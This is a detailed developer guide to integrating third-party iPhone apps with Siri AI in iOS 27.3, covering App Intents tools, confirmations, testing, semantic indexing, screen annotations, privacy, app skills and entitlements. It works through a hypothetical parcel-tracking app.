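Apple introduced a way around this 30-second limit in June, before the tools existed. To get extra time, the developer describes the action as a `LongRunningIntent`, and the action's code regularly reports its progress. According to *App Intents in iOS 27*, the system may end the extra time early if the reports stop. The system also uses the reports to draw a progress bar in a Live Activity, so Parcel Desk's developer doesn't have to design one. Apple demonstrated the method with a photo upload that had kept failing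 at the limit. The upload's Live Activity included a stop button.

If the user presses that button, the app may have to delete a half-finished file. Apple's framework lets the app distinguish a deliberate cancellation from one caused by a timeout. After a timeout, Parcel Desk could keep the papers it has already downloaded and continue later.

Since tools are App Intents, these methods should work for them too. It is less clear how the result gets back into the conversation. On Apple's forum in June, a developer asked how to handle an action that responds immediately but finishes minutes later, and whether the app could then call back with the result. Showing the user the download's progress in a Live Activity is different from having Siri AI announce that the papers are ready.

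### Confirmation before consequential actions

"Check Delivery" can run without asking the user because it changes nothing. "Redirect Delivery" should ask first, because if Siri AI misunderstands "send the shoes next door" and redirects the lamp, the courier may leave it with the wrong neighbour before the user notices.

An App Intent can ask the user to confirm before it continues. Since June 2024, Apple has also let developers attach conditions to this request. Parcel Desk's "Redirect Delivery" action could state the parcel and the new address, then wait for the user to confirm. The app might skip this step for saved addresses to avoid tiresome questions.

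The system can add a confirmation itself for content that other people can see. In an example from *App Intents in iOS 27*, deleting a photo album that the user shares with their family should prompt a more cautious question than deleting a private one.

According to Apple's documentation, automatic confirmation applies to shared and public content and depends on the developer having recorded who can see it. TWiT's recap claims more than the documentation supports when it states that destructive actions "always prompt for confirmation". A parcel that only its recipient tracks is neither shared nor public, so Parcel Desk's developer should not rely on the system to ask before redirecting it.

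The same applies to the bookings and orders that Apple gave as examples when announcing the preview. A restaurant booking is private, but a mistake can still cost the user a deposit. The developer can have the app read back the restaurant, date and number of guests before it books. An undo option can restore a parcel archived by mistake, but it doesn't help once a shop has shipped an order.

### How the answer appears

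The courier reports that the shoes are out for delivery, and "Check Delivery" returns this status to Siri AI. The developer can let Siri AI word the reply or shape the wording in the app. In its session *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence*, Apple demonstrated the first, simpler method with CosmoTunes, a sample music app. The app's code adds a song to a playlist, and Siri writes the response.

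Siri AI might therefore tell the user, "Your shoes are out for delivery and should arrive at about ten past four." The developer did not write this sentence. If the exact wording matters, for instance because a courier promises a two-hour window rather than a precise time, the developer can supply the response instead.

An app can also show a snippet, a small panel with its own content inside Siri's answer. Parcel Desk's snippet could contain a map and a button for redirecting the parcel. From iOS 27.3, Voorhees writes, developers can customise how snippets look, much as Apple does for its own apps. Based on earlier years, Voorhees expects iOS 27.3 in January, but the App Store will not accept tools until spring. Custom snippets may therefore reach the public a few months before the actions they suit best.

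Developers also need to write messages for failures. If the courier's server doesn't respond, Parcel Desk can return an explanation in the user's language, such as "The courier's tracking service is down", so the user knows to try again later. A general error could make them think Siri AI had misunderstood the question.

### Testing whether Siri AI picks the right tool

A custom tool can fail because the app's code returns the wrong parcel or because Siri AI never calls the code. Apple has separate testing systems for these two problems, and its engineers recommended using them in a fixed order.

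Developers start with the testing framework described in Apple's *App Intents Testing*. It checks App Intents, entities and their connections to features such as Siri and Spotlight. These tests are deterministic, so the same input should always produce the same result. Parcel Desk's developer can give "Check Delivery" a parcel with a known status and confirm that the app returns that status. Other tests can check that the parcel appears in the search index and that the app correctly identifies the parcel on the screen.

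Passing these tests doesn't prove that Siri AI will use the action. J0hn, the developer of the picture app in the previous section, had App Intents that passed in Apple's testing framework during the summer, but Siri did not run them.

Siri Evaluations test the choice itself. The developer sets up a scenario with a request and checks which tools or skills Siri AI calls. Gubarenko describes this as testing its "trajectory", the path it takes through the available tools. For Parcel Desk, a useful set of requests would include several ways of asking the same thing:

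- "Where is my delivery?", "Has the courier been?" and "Any news on the shoes?" should all lead to "Check Delivery".
- "Can next door take it?" should lead to "Redirect Delivery".
- "Cancel my order" should lead to none of the three tools, because Parcel Desk can track parcels but cannot cancel purchases.

The last request matters as much as the others because a tool with a vague description could pass every test where it is the right choice and still run when it shouldn't.

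When a developer asked whether one language model could judge another's results at scale, a common way to test AI software, the engineers said that Siri Evaluations instead compare Siri AI's calls with the scenario. Apple's separate evaluation framework supports such judges for apps that use its language models directly.

The engineers mentioned that Siri Integration Advisor helps developers adopt tools, but Gubarenko's summary doesn't explain what it does. The Xcode 27.3 beta also includes instructions for AI coding assistants. Voorhees says the instructions help developers add Siri support to an app and test it.

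Apple's engineers gave no success rates at the session, and the accounts by Gubarenko, Voorhees and Morgan contain none. Developers therefore don't know whether a well-described tool works for 99% of requests or 80%. A rate of 80% might be tolerable for checking a parcel, since the user can repeat the question, but it would be far too low for placing orders.

Developers can measure the rate for their own apps, but it is unclear how much testing Apple will allow. The engineers had no definite answer when asked whether the usage limits for Siri Evaluations and Siri AI apply to the developer or the end user, and suggested asking on the forum. They also did not say how often to repeat the tests. Apple can change the models on its servers without any change to Parcel Desk, so a developer who tests the app in December would be wise to rerun the same requests before submitting it in spring.

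## How Siri AI uses app content, personal context and the screen

When someone asks "Where is my delivery?", Siri AI must identify which delivery they mean before an app can look it up. The details that identify it may be in the app's content, in the user's messages or on the screen. Personal context, onscreen awareness and natural language are separate abilities that developers support in different ways, although Apple's November announcement, which Tsai quotes, mentions them together.

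### Three separate abilities

**Natural-language understanding** is the ability to work out what someone wants from ordinary wording. For "Set a timer for a quarter of an hour", Siri AI only has to interpret "a quarter of an hour" as 15 minutes and uses no information about the user or the screen.

**Personal context** comes from the user's own content. In a WWDC26 talk, Apple's Dan Niemeyer gave the example "When and where is my next meeting?" Siri AI can find the answer in the user's calendar, even though it isn't on the screen.

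**Onscreen awareness** uses what is on the display instead. Another of Niemeyer's examples, "Explain this text", works for an article even if the user doesn't know the author and has never mentioned the subject.

Both of these requests also need language understanding, because the user makes them in words. Some requests need all three. In *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, Tsai (2026) quotes Apple's example of a fan looking at a sports team's website who asks Siri to add all the upcoming home games to their calendar. Siri AI identifies the team from the screen. If the fan also asked it to leave out games that clash with work, Siri AI would need personal context too.

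According to MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026), personal context separates Siri AI from chatbots such as Claude, because Siri can search the emails, messages, photos and files on the phone. In a review that Tsai also quotes, Viticci found Siri AI's models weaker than the competition but came to value Siri AI because it can do things in apps that other assistants cannot. For third-party apps, this advantage depends on how much of their content developers make available.

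### How an app's content becomes searchable

Developers describe an app's content as app entities, then add those entities to the Spotlight semantic index, because Siri AI does not search the app's private database. Cassinelli's *How To Register Relevant Content From Your App With the System* reproduces a session in which Apple calls this indexing the primary way Siri retrieves an app's content.

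In Parcel Desk, a shortened description of a parcel could look like this:

```swift
struct ParcelEntity: IndexedEntity {
    let id: String

    @Property(indexingKey: \.displayName)
    var contents: String      // "Black running shoes"

    @Property
    var trackingNumber: String
}
```

Apple's *IndexedEntity* describes the type in the first line as being for entities that belong in the app's Spotlight index. The indexing key makes a property searchable in Spotlight, so in this example people can find a parcel by its contents but not by its tracking number. The app then passes its parcels to the `indexAppEntities` method, which adds them to the index.

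Searching by meaning lets people describe something without knowing what the app calls it. Niemeyer's example was "Show the messages with Flare about movies", where Flare is a character in a sample chat app. Siri can find a message that mentions a film's title even if the word "movies" isn't in it. Someone could also ask for "the trainers I ordered" and find a parcel that Parcel Desk lists as "Black running shoes".

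The app also has to keep the index up to date. Antonio Cancio, an App Intents engineer at Apple, advised developers to add entities to the index when people create content, update them when important properties change and delete them when people remove the content. Spotlight may also request that an app reindex everything.

If Parcel Desk indexes a delivery status in the morning and doesn't update it, Siri AI could still find "in transit" in the index at four o'clock, after the courier has delivered the parcel. The developer would do better to index the sender and contents, which rarely change, and have the "Check Delivery" action get the current status from the courier.

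### Indexed content without a schema

Before iOS 27.3, Spotlight search could find indexed content that had no schema, but Siri could not. An Apple engineer confirmed this in June 2026 in the forum thread *IndexedEntity vs CoreSpotlight*. But Divya Ravi, who signed as a senior iOS engineer, wrote in the same thread that such content could still join the semantic index that Siri AI uses.

*IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, by the developer of an app for Ohio State University, describes indexing campus buildings, assignments and accessible entrances. All of them appeared in Spotlight, but when the developer asked Siri about them, it searched the web instead. A disabled student could therefore find the accessible entrance to Orton Hall by typing a search in Spotlight, but not by asking Siri.

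The 27.3 preview drops the schema requirement for indexed content. This should solve the student's problem, because the app has already indexed the entrance.

Siri AI may not be able to answer every question about what it finds. In June, Albert, a member of Apple's developer relations team, told the Ohio State developer that Siri could not answer "How many accessible entrances does Orton Hall have?" from the building's properties unless the app had an App Intent for that question. Apple announced that Siri AI can "surface" the entity, but this could mean only showing it, not answering questions about it. The developer can avoid depending on Siri AI for the answer by writing an App Intent that takes a building and returns its entrances.

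The release date of the wider search is also uncertain. Voorhees reports that apps with tools and skills can go to the App Store in the spring, but gives no date for the wider search. An app that already indexes its content might benefit as soon as its users install iOS 27.3.

### How Siri AI works out what "this one" means

Siri AI can read the text on the screen when someone starts a request, even if the developer has done nothing to support it. But Cancio said this understanding is "limited to exactly what's in the pixels". If an album is open in a music app, Siri AI might read the track names but be unable to play one, because it can't match each name to an entity. It might also be unable to answer a question about the artist if the artist's name isn't on the screen.

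Developers supply the missing link by annotating the app's interface, which means attaching an entity's identifier to the part of the screen that shows it. The method depends on the layout:

| What is on the screen | How the developer identifies it |
|---|---|
| One main item, such as a parcel's details | A user activity (`NSUserActivity`) linked to the entity |
| A few items | An annotation on each item |
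| A long list | One annotation for the list, from which the system gets identifiers as it needs them |
| A drawing, such as a map with several parcels on it | Code that reports each entity's position and whether the user has selected it |

If Parcel Desk's list shows shoes, a lamp and a book, Siri AI can use the annotations to connect "the second one" to the lamp's entity and pass it to "Check Delivery". If the user selects the lamp and then scrolls it out of view, Siri AI can still discover the selection through an annotation for the whole list, because only an annotation on a single row disappears with that row.

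Cancio warned that if Siri can't identify the entities on screen quickly enough, it may ask for clarification or play the wrong song. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the system request only each entity's short text description, so the app doesn't have to load the full content from its database.

Annotations can also help when the app isn't open. Developers can attach entities to notifications, alarms and the system's record of what is playing. Someone wearing AirPods can then hear a message and reply to it, or say "Play the live version" to switch to another recording of the current song. For music, Apple recommends listing entities from most to least specific, such as the song before its artist.

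### Passing content from one app to another

Suppose Parcel Desk is showing the lamp's pickup point, and the user says "Give me directions to this place in Maps." Siri AI can use the annotation to identify which pickup point the user means, but Maps can't read a Parcel Desk entity. Parcel Desk has to provide the location in a form that Maps can use.

Apple's framework has common formats for people, names and places. According to Apple's documentation, ordinary files are not enough because Maps, for example, can't generate directions from a picture of a landmark. Parcel Desk's developer can instead supply the pickup point as a `PlaceDescriptor`, Apple's format for a place, without writing separate code for each navigation app.

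Apps can also receive content through Siri AI. Suppose the user has a neighbour's contact details open and asks Siri AI to add the neighbour to Parcel Desk. The app receives the details as an `IntentPerson`, Apple's format for a person, and the developer decides what the app does with them. It can match the neighbour to an existing entry in its address book, or create a new entry if there isn't one. Without the matching step, the user could end up with several entries for the same neighbour.

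### Hard cases

#### Content that the app never indexed

Some content is impractical to index because there is too much of it, it is stored on a server, or it changes too often. Parcel Desk's courier might have 30,000 pickup points, most of them in towns the user will never visit. If the user asks for one that is open late, Siri AI won't find it in the semantic index.

The developer can still help Siri AI find it with an `EntityStringQuery`. Siri passes the user's words to the app, which has to interpret them itself and return matching entities. If the app searches only for exact words, "open late" won't match a shop whose entry reads "08:00–22:00".

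Apple's sample music app uses a more structured method. It indexes playlists but not individual songs, and it receives song searches as an `AudioSearch`, which distinguishes a search for specific words from a general request such as "Play CosmoTunes". Apple designed this format for audio, so Parcel Desk's developer would more likely write a tool with parameters for the area and opening time.

The in-app search schema is a simpler fallback. Siri passes the search text to the app, which opens its own results page. The user has to choose a pickup point there, but this is better than Siri AI searching the web and finding a shop that the courier doesn't use.

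#### Two similar parcels on the screen

Two pairs of shoes from the same shop are on their way, and Parcel Desk lists both as "Shoes". The user says "Send this one next door." Annotations identify the rows as different entities, but "this one" could mean either. If the user has selected a row, that is good evidence that they mean that pair. Saying "Send the second one next door" would also make it clear which pair they mean.

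If neither parcel is selected, the safest response is for Siri to ask which one the user means. Siri can list similar entities using the title, subtitle and image that the developer supplied for each. The user couldn't tell apart two entries called "Shoes", so the developer should add a subtitle such as "Black, arriving Tuesday". The subtitle also makes any later confirmation more useful, since Siri can use it there with the title.

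#### A request that combines a message with an app's data

A friend called Sam has sent a text: "Could you send the lamp to 14 Mill Lane instead?" With the message open, the user says "Redirect the lamp to this address in Parcel Desk." Siri AI now has to combine information from several places:

1. It takes the address from the message on the screen.
2. It finds the lamp among the parcels that Parcel Desk has indexed.
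3. It passes the lamp and the address to the app's "Redirect Delivery" action, which should ask the user to confirm before it contacts the courier.

If the user asks a week later, the message is no longer on the screen, so Siri AI has to use personal context instead of onscreen awareness to handle "Redirect the lamp to the address Sam sent me." This is harder because Sam may have sent several addresses since then. Siri AI could find the right lamp and still send it to Sam's old flat. The confirmation should include the full address, because the user couldn't spot that mistake from "Redirect the lamp to Sam?"

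This kind of request is more reliable when the message contains a link, because a link normally leads to one particular item, while "the lamp" could match two parcels. Cancio's example was "Play that playlist Glow sent me", where Glow is another character in the chat app. The music app receives the link and uses it to find the playlist. A Parcel Desk tool that accepts tracking links could make requests about parcels more reliable in the same way.

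### What an app shares and what it learns

Developers share different information with the system depending on which features they adopt, and each kind has its own limits:

| Feature | What the system receives | How the developer can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight index | Descriptions of the app's content | Index fewer kinds of content, leave out sensitive properties and delete old entries |
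| Screen annotations | Which entities are on the screen, and sometimes their position | Leave sensitive parts of the screen without annotations |
| Content transfer | A version of an entity that other apps can use | Export only the details another app needs |
| Interaction donations | A record of actions that people take in the app's own interface | Donate fewer actions, or none |

Donations help Siri AI choose between apps, and they can also give it information about an activity in progress. For example, a driver might start navigation by tapping in a third-party maps app, then ask Siri to add a stop. If the app has donated the first action, Siri can identify the journey the driver means. Cancio said the system keeps donations in a temporary transcript and may ignore an app that sends too many.

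Removing an indexing key does not necessarily keep a property from Siri AI. Suppose Parcel Desk stores the user's front door code. Without an indexing key, people can't search for the code, but Niemeyer explained that when Siri finds an entity, it also fills in the entity's property values. Parcel Desk's developer should therefore leave the door code out of the entity.

What an app shows on screen needs similar care, because leaving out an annotation keeps Siri AI from connecting visible text to an entity but doesn't hide the text. If the door code is on display when the user starts a request, Siri AI may be able to read it. In *WebKit interop with AppIntents*, an Apple engineer wrote that Siri sees everything an app displays as pixels, including a web page inside the app. Apple's documentation describes the data in an app's interface as private to the app unless the developer annotates it.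 The two statements are compatible if the documentation refers to the data behind the screen.

Siri AI also gives an app the information it needs to carry out a request. When Siri AI redirects the lamp, Parcel Desk receives a reference to the parcel and the new address. It doesn't receive Sam's other messages, because the action has no parameter for them. If a parameter accepts free text, Siri AI could fill it with more of the message than the courier needs. An app that handles searches itself also receives the user's search words. Once Parcel Desk receives the address, the app's privacy policy applies to it.

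### Apple's privacy promises and the user's controls

Apple says the Spotlight index works entirely on the device (MacTech, 2026). It also says outside experts can verify its privacy promise for Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Support semantic search with Core Spotlight* (2024) had already described the index as private and on-device.

These statements don't settle whether indexed content ever leaves the device. The index could stay on the phone while Siri AI sends one matching entry to Apple's servers as part of a request. That seems likely for requests that use custom tools, because Siri AI processes those requests on the servers. If so, users depend on Apple's promises about its servers as well as the security of their own phones.

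In June, a developer asked in the forum thread *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas* whether Apple sends indexed content to its servers to prepare or search the index. The developer also asked how to exclude sensitive entities or individual fields, and whether the system clears an app's entries when someone signs out. Nobody replied that month.

Developers can delete the entries themselves, so they don't have to wait for an answer about signing out. Deleting them is especially important on a family iPad. If one person signs out of Parcel Desk and another signs in, old entries could let Siri AI reveal a birthday present that the first person ordered.

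Users have some control during a request. They can close a private message before asking Siri AI about something else, choose between similar items and refuse an action when Siri AI asks for confirmation. In July, people who tested Siri AI with electric car apps reported that it asked for permission before accessing an app. Apple has promised that Siri AI will credit an app when it uses the app's content for personal context, so a user given an old delivery time would be able to see whether it came from Parcel Desk or from an email in Mail.

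## App skills for requests with several steps

Some requests take several actions. A user of Parcel Desk might say, "I'm away from Friday to Tuesday, so don't let anything sit on the doorstep." Siri AI has to find the parcels due on those days, ask the courier to hold them and make other arrangements for any the courier can't hold. Parcel Desk has a tool for each job, but the tools' descriptions don't include instructions for using them together.

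In the 27.3 betas, developers can write an app skill that describes how Siri AI should combine several App Intents to answer a request with several steps. A developer asked on Apple's forum in June how Siri AI would do this.

An **app skill** is a set of written instructions for combining an app's tools, which perform actions such as holding a parcel. In documentation that Viticci quotes, Apple suggests that developers explain which App Intent to use for each step, the order of the steps, how to tell similar actions or items apart, and what Siri AI should not do. iMagazine's *Siri AI otwiera się na deweloperów poprzez „app skills”* (2026), a Polish news report, gives the example of a flight-tracking app whose skill identifies the right App Intents for each type of request.

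### When an app needs a skill

Siri AI can also chain tools without a skill. If a coach asks it to add a player to a team and then open that team, the request already gives the steps in order. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers recommended adding a skill when Siri AI needs knowledge of the app's subject, or when the right sequence varies between requests.

Morgan's sample skill for Elite Hoops contains knowledge of the first kind. Coaches often describe a basketball concept instead of naming a saved play, so Morgan instructs Siri AI to search the notes as well as the names. The skill also distinguishes a reusable drill from the copy of that drill in one day's practice plan. Siri AI needs this distinction to attach a comment such as "that drill went badly today" to the right one.

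In the holiday request, for example, the steps depend on whether the courier can hold every parcel. If it can, Siri AI only needs to check the dates and place the hold. If the courier refuses to hold one, Siri AI also has to suggest a neighbour and redirect that parcel.

Steps that must always run in the same order belong in a tool instead. Suppose the courier charges €2 to send a parcel to a pickup point, and Parcel Desk must take the payment before it changes the address. The engineers advised combining such steps into one tool, so that the app's code enforces the order.

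### What the file contains

A skill is a text file called `SKILL.md`. It starts with front matter, a short block of labelled values in a plain-text format called YAML, with a line of three dashes at each end. The main part follows and is in Markdown.

Parcel Desk's skill for the holiday request could look like this:

```markdown
---
name: going-away
description: Keep parcels off the doorstep while the user is away from home.
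---
Work out the first and last day of the absence. If one is
missing, ask for it.
```

Find the parcels that have not arrived. Use the check delivery
tool to get their current delivery dates.

Pass all the parcels due during the absence to the hold delivery
tool together. If the courier can't hold a parcel, suggest a neighbour
from the user's saved addresses. Use the redirect delivery tool
once the user has chosen a neighbour.

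Do not use the report missing parcel tool for a parcel that is
late or on hold.
```

The developer adds a Skills Bundle to the app in Xcode and gives each skill a folder inside it. In the layout Morgan shows, this file's path would be `Skills.skillsbundle/Skills/going-away/SKILL.md`.

The instructions refer to "the check delivery tool" rather than `CheckDelivery`, its name in the app's code. Apple's engineers recommended this kind of ordinary language, and gave "get car tool" as an example. They also wanted the names, descriptions and instructions to support one another. If the instructions mentioned "the tracking lookup" while the tool's title was "Check Delivery", Siri AI would have to infer that they were the same thing.

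### How Siri AI loads a skill

Apple calls the software that manages these steps the **agentic planner** in iOS 27's code. AI developers call this kind of program a harness, which supplies a language model with information and runs the tools the model chooses. Viticci examined the system software of the iOS 27.3 beta and found two new functions for skills, `view_skill` and `get_skill_response`, and two new kinds of information that the planner gives the model.

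For the holiday request, they would fit together as follows:

1. Siri AI receives `available_skills`, a list of the skills it can choose from. The list has each skill's name and description but not its instructions.
2. The description of `going-away` matches the request, so Siri AI uses `view_skill` to load that skill's instructions.
3. The instructions reach the model as `activated_skill_instructions`. Siri AI follows them for the current turn, meaning the user's latest message and the response to it, and calls Parcel Desk's tools as needed.
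4. Through `get_skill_response`, the system receives either a result, such as "Three parcels are on hold until Wednesday", or a follow-up question, such as "Which neighbour should take the lamp?"

Viticci lists the four items without giving their full order, but the order follows from what each one does. It also matches Morgan's account, in which Siri first reads the description to decide whether a skill applies, then reads the instructions.

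It is unclear whether the list in the first step includes an app's skills only when the app's tools are available, such as when the user has named the app or has it open. Until developers test this, a user with Parcel Desk closed is better off ending the request with "in Parcel Desk".

#### Why the full text stays out at first

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant text can make its responses worse. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In other agents that use the same file format, a skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens, and its full instructions can take up nearly 5,000. For a phone with 30 skills, the names and descriptions would total about 3,000 tokens. Loading all the full instructions could take almost 150,000, mostly for apps unrelated to the request.

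Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, calls this approach progressive disclosure. Claude starts with only the name and description of each installed skill, which are enough to show when the skill is useful.

Siri AI may never open a skill with a poor description, however good its instructions are. If Parcel Desk's developer had written "Manages absence periods", Siri AI might not connect the skill with a request that mentions a doorstep. "Helps with parcels" would be too broad, since Siri AI could then open the skill for "Where is my delivery?", which needs only one tool.

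### Apple's sneaker example

Apple's own example of a complex request, which Viticci quotes, is "send my favorite sneakers to my partner", followed by the name of a messaging app. The request is short, but it involves a shopping app, the user's contacts and the messaging app:

| Step | Kind of step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sneakers that the user has marked as favourites | Search | The shopping app has described its products as app entities and made the favourites searchable |
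| Work out who "my partner" is and find that person in Contacts | Contact lookup, using personal context | The user's information identifies the partner |
| Transfer the sneaker information to the messaging app | Conversion | The shopping app can export a product in a form the other app accepts, such as text or a link |
| Send the message | Action | The messaging app has an action for sending messages |

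Other people see only the result of the last step, but a mistake in any earlier step carries through to it. If the user's contacts still list a former partner as the current one, Siri AI could find the right shoes and run the right action but send the message to the wrong person. The user's best chance to notice the mistake is when Siri AI shows the draft, if the draft includes the recipient's name and the product.

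Siri AI could already identify people and send messages in iOS 27.0, but it couldn't have found the sneakers, because no schema covers them.

A skill could help with the parts of the request that depend on the shopping app. Its developer might explain that "favourites" means products the user has saved with a heart, not those they buy most often. If the user has saved six pairs, the skill could instruct Siri AI to ask which pair to send.

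The developer doesn't know which messaging app each customer uses, so the skill shouldn't depend on a particular one. In the Elite Hoops skill, Morgan tells Siri AI to share the selected content with whatever destination the coach asked for, and to ask first if the recipient is unclear.

### The limit of 32 tool calls

Siri AI can make up to 32 tool calls within a skill, according to Gubarenko and Voorhees. This limit is separate from the maximum of 40 tools per app. An app with three tools could still reach 32 calls if Siri AI called them repeatedly.

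The holiday request would normally stay well below the limit. With ten parcels on the way, Siri AI might call "Check Delivery" ten times, "Hold Delivery" once for the eight parcels the courier can hold, and "Redirect Delivery" twice for the others, for a total of 13 calls.

If a small business using Parcel Desk had 35 parcels on the way, Siri AI would run out of calls while checking the dates, before putting anything on hold. Changing "Check Delivery" to accept a group of parcels would reduce the 35 checks to one. Rewriting the skill's instructions wouldn't solve the problem.

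Gubarenko doesn't report what happens when a request needs a 33rd call. Stopping there during the checks would do no harm, because they change nothing. But if "Redirect Delivery" handled one parcel at a time, a user with 40 parcels could end up with only some of them redirected. Parcel Desk's developer should test a request of that size and make sure the user can see which parcels have changed.

Older phones don't have a lower limit. The engineers said that skills work the same way on every iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence.

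### What a skill cannot guarantee

In its documentation, Apple encourages developers to write the order of the steps, and what Siri AI should avoid, in the skill. At the November session, however, Apple's engineers emphasised that a skill guides the model but does not guarantee the order of the steps. Siri AI can also call one of the app's tools directly, without following the skill.

The last paragraph of Parcel Desk's file is therefore only advice. Siri AI might still report a late parcel as missing, perhaps because the user sounds certain that someone has stolen it. If a false report would cause trouble with the courier, the developer should put the rule in the code of "Report Missing Parcel", which can reject reports for any parcel that is on hold or still in transit. Likewise, the developer should put the confirmation for "Redirect Delivery" in its code, not only in the skill.

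Developers can use Siri Evaluations to measure how often Siri AI departs from a skill. These tests can show that departures are rare, but they can't rule them out.

### The skills Apple wrote

Apple included three skills of its own in the first beta of iOS 27.3, according to Viticci. One is for selecting and editing text in Notes. A skill suits this task because the order of steps matters. If Siri AI replaces text before selecting the right passage, it could overwrite the wrong part of a note.

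Viticci also noticed that Apple's skills for managing files mention bash commands, which people type to control a computer. Apple uses these commands to explain its own tools by comparison. For example, a skill could describe a tool that moves files as the equivalent of `mv`, the bash command for moving a file.

This probably works because language models' training data contains many bash commands and very few descriptions of Apple's new tools. The comparison doesn't mean an app skill can run bash commands on an iPhone. According to Viticci, the tools behind these skills are based on App Intents.

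A file management skill could help with Apple's example of archiving old files. Siri AI has to find them by date, choose a destination and move them, and a mistake could affect hundreds of documents.

*Siri AI keeps on improving* (Snell, 2026) quotes Viticci's prediction that Apple is building a fuller "Siri Agent" for iOS 28. The code in the beta is good evidence that Siri AI can load skills while it works on a request, but it provides little evidence of how well Siri AI follows them. Viticci also wrote that during Siri AI's first two months it was never quite clear what would work inside apps and what would break.

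### How app skills compare with skills for Claude and Codex

Anthropic developed the format and then released it as an open standard called Agent Skills, as API Evangelist's *Agent Skills* explains. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex also uses it. According to Viticci, Apple is "fully supporting" the standard.

The published examples support this for the main file. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a folder with a `SKILL.md` file that has YAML front matter followed by Markdown, and Morgan's sample has this form. The evidence is weaker for the folder's optional parts, which are reference documents, templates and scripts (small programs that the agent can run). Morgan's bundle has none of these, and neither Viticci nor Voorhees describes Siri AI running a script from an app's skill.

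Besides a name and description, the front matter can include fields for a licence, compatibility, other metadata and allowed tools, according to Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (SKILL.md format, verbatim)*. Developers who want to keep Siri AI away from certain actions can more safely leave them out of the app's tools than rely on the allowed tools field, since Apple's engineers said that Siri AI can call tools without going through a skill.

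Scripts let a skill add abilities as well as instructions. In Anthropic's example, Claude understood PDF files well but had limited ability to edit them, so it had trouble filling in a form until a skill gave it that ability. In an iPhone app, the ability to hold a parcel has to come from an App Intent. If Parcel Desk's developer deleted the "Hold Delivery" tool and kept the skill, Siri AI would have instructions for something it could no longer do.

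#### What developers can reuse

The developer Steve Troughton-Smith, whose post Tsai reproduces, was pleased that Apple had chosen Markdown files in a bundle. He wrote that they could guide Siri "and, clearly, any agent like Claude or Codex". Claude and Codex could use the text as guidance, but they would need more than that to do the same work.

| Part of Parcel Desk's skill | Use in Claude or Codex |
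|---|---|
| The `SKILL.md` file, with its name and description | The format is the same, though the developer has to put a copy where the other agent can find it |
| Advice about dates, holds and neighbours | Reusable almost as written |
| References to the check, hold and redirect tools | Useful only if the developer gives the other agent equivalent tools |
| The user's parcels and saved addresses | The other agent needs its own access to this data |

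The Model Context Protocol is one way to supply the missing tools. If Parcel Desk's courier service offered tools for checking, holding and redirecting deliveries through that protocol, Claude could follow nearly the same instructions on a computer that has never run the app. The developer would have to build the connection and decide how users sign in. They would also have to rebuild the safeguards, because a confirmation written into the "Redirect Delivery" App Intent protects only requests that run that intent.

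Reuse in the other direction has similar limits. A company that has a skill for Claude could reuse the skill's explanations of customers' vocabulary and common mistakes in Siri AI. But if the skill uses a Python script to calculate delivery dates, the company should plan to rewrite that calculation as part of an App Intent.

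## What a developer needs in place of a special entitlement

Apple does not appear to require special permission for custom tools or app skills. To test them, a developer needs the 27.3 betas, the matching version of Xcode and testers who can install an unreleased build of the app. Customers will have to wait until at least spring 2027.

### How an entitlement works

An **entitlement** is a permission recorded in an app's code signature that lets the app use a protected system feature. The code signature is a digital seal that identifies the developer and reveals whether anyone has altered the app since they signed it. Each entitlement consists of a key and a value. This is the one for SiriKit, the older framework that connected apps to Siri:

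```xml
<key>com.apple.developer.siri</key>
<true/>
```

The entitlement takes effect in several steps:

1. The developer turns on a capability in Xcode, which adds the key to the app's entitlements file.
2. Xcode signs the app and copies the key into the signature.
3. Xcode also adds a provisioning profile, a file signed by Apple that lists the entitlements this developer may use in this app.
4. The device compares the signature with the profile, and refuses to run the app if the signature contains an entitlement that the profile doesn't allow.
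5. When the app tries to use the protected feature, the system checks for the key.

Developers can't get around this by adding the key to the file themselves, because they can't change Apple's profile. An entitlement doesn't replace the user's consent. A fitness app, for example, needs an entitlement to use Apple's health database, and it still has to ask each user for access to their data.

For many capabilities, Apple updates the profile as soon as the developer turns them on. SiriKit worked this way, so a developer could add its entitlement in Xcode without explaining the app to Apple. *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026*, a developer newsletter, reports that Apple deprecated SiriKit in June. Existing SiriKit code can still work, but Xcode now warns developers who build an app with it. The newsletter describes App Intents as the only supported way for Siri to call a third-party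 app.

CarPlay, which puts iPhone apps on a car's display, has stricter requirements. The developer of a navigation app has to apply to Apple for the CarPlay entitlement and accept additional terms. The developer can create a profile that includes the entitlement only after Apple approves the application and adds the entitlement to the developer's account. Apple allows only certain kinds of app in CarPlay, so Parcel Desk might never qualify.

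If Siri AI's custom tools needed an entitlement like SiriKit's, developers would have one more setting to turn on. But an entitlement like CarPlay's would let Apple decide which kinds of app may take part, making the preview much less open than the announcement suggests.

### The evidence that the preview needs none

The claim that the preview needs no special entitlement is an inference, because the passages Tsai quotes from Apple's announcement do not mention entitlements.

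Apple says the preview lets "any developer" integrate an app with Siri AI. This is the best evidence that Apple doesn't have to approve each app first, since the statement would otherwise be misleading. Developers might still have to turn on a switch in Xcode, which any of them could do.

Developers' accounts of the setup also suggest that no special entitlement is needed. Steve Troughton-Smith, whom Tsai quotes, mentions only adding a bundle of skills, and Voorhees mentions only marking App Intents as tools. App Intents has never needed the SiriKit entitlement, so an app that offers App Shortcuts can work with Siri without it.

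None of this is conclusive, because Tsai shortened the announcement and Voorhees wrote only a brief account of a long session. Apple normally names an entitlement's key in its technical documentation, so the absence of a key from a news item is weak evidence.

A developer can test the claim directly. Parcel Desk's developer could mark "Check Delivery" as a tool, leave the app's capabilities unchanged and ask Siri AI about a parcel. To see exactly which entitlements the finished app contains, the developer can run this command on a Mac:

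```bash
codesign -d --entitlements - "Parcel Desk.app"
```

If Siri AI runs the action and the list contains nothing related to Siri, the tool works without a special entitlement in that build. The App Store version could still need one. Apple made this distinction in iOS 26 for adapters, which are add-on files that specialise its on-device language model for a task. Developers could train and test an adapter without an entitlement, but had to request one from Apple before giving the adapter to customers.

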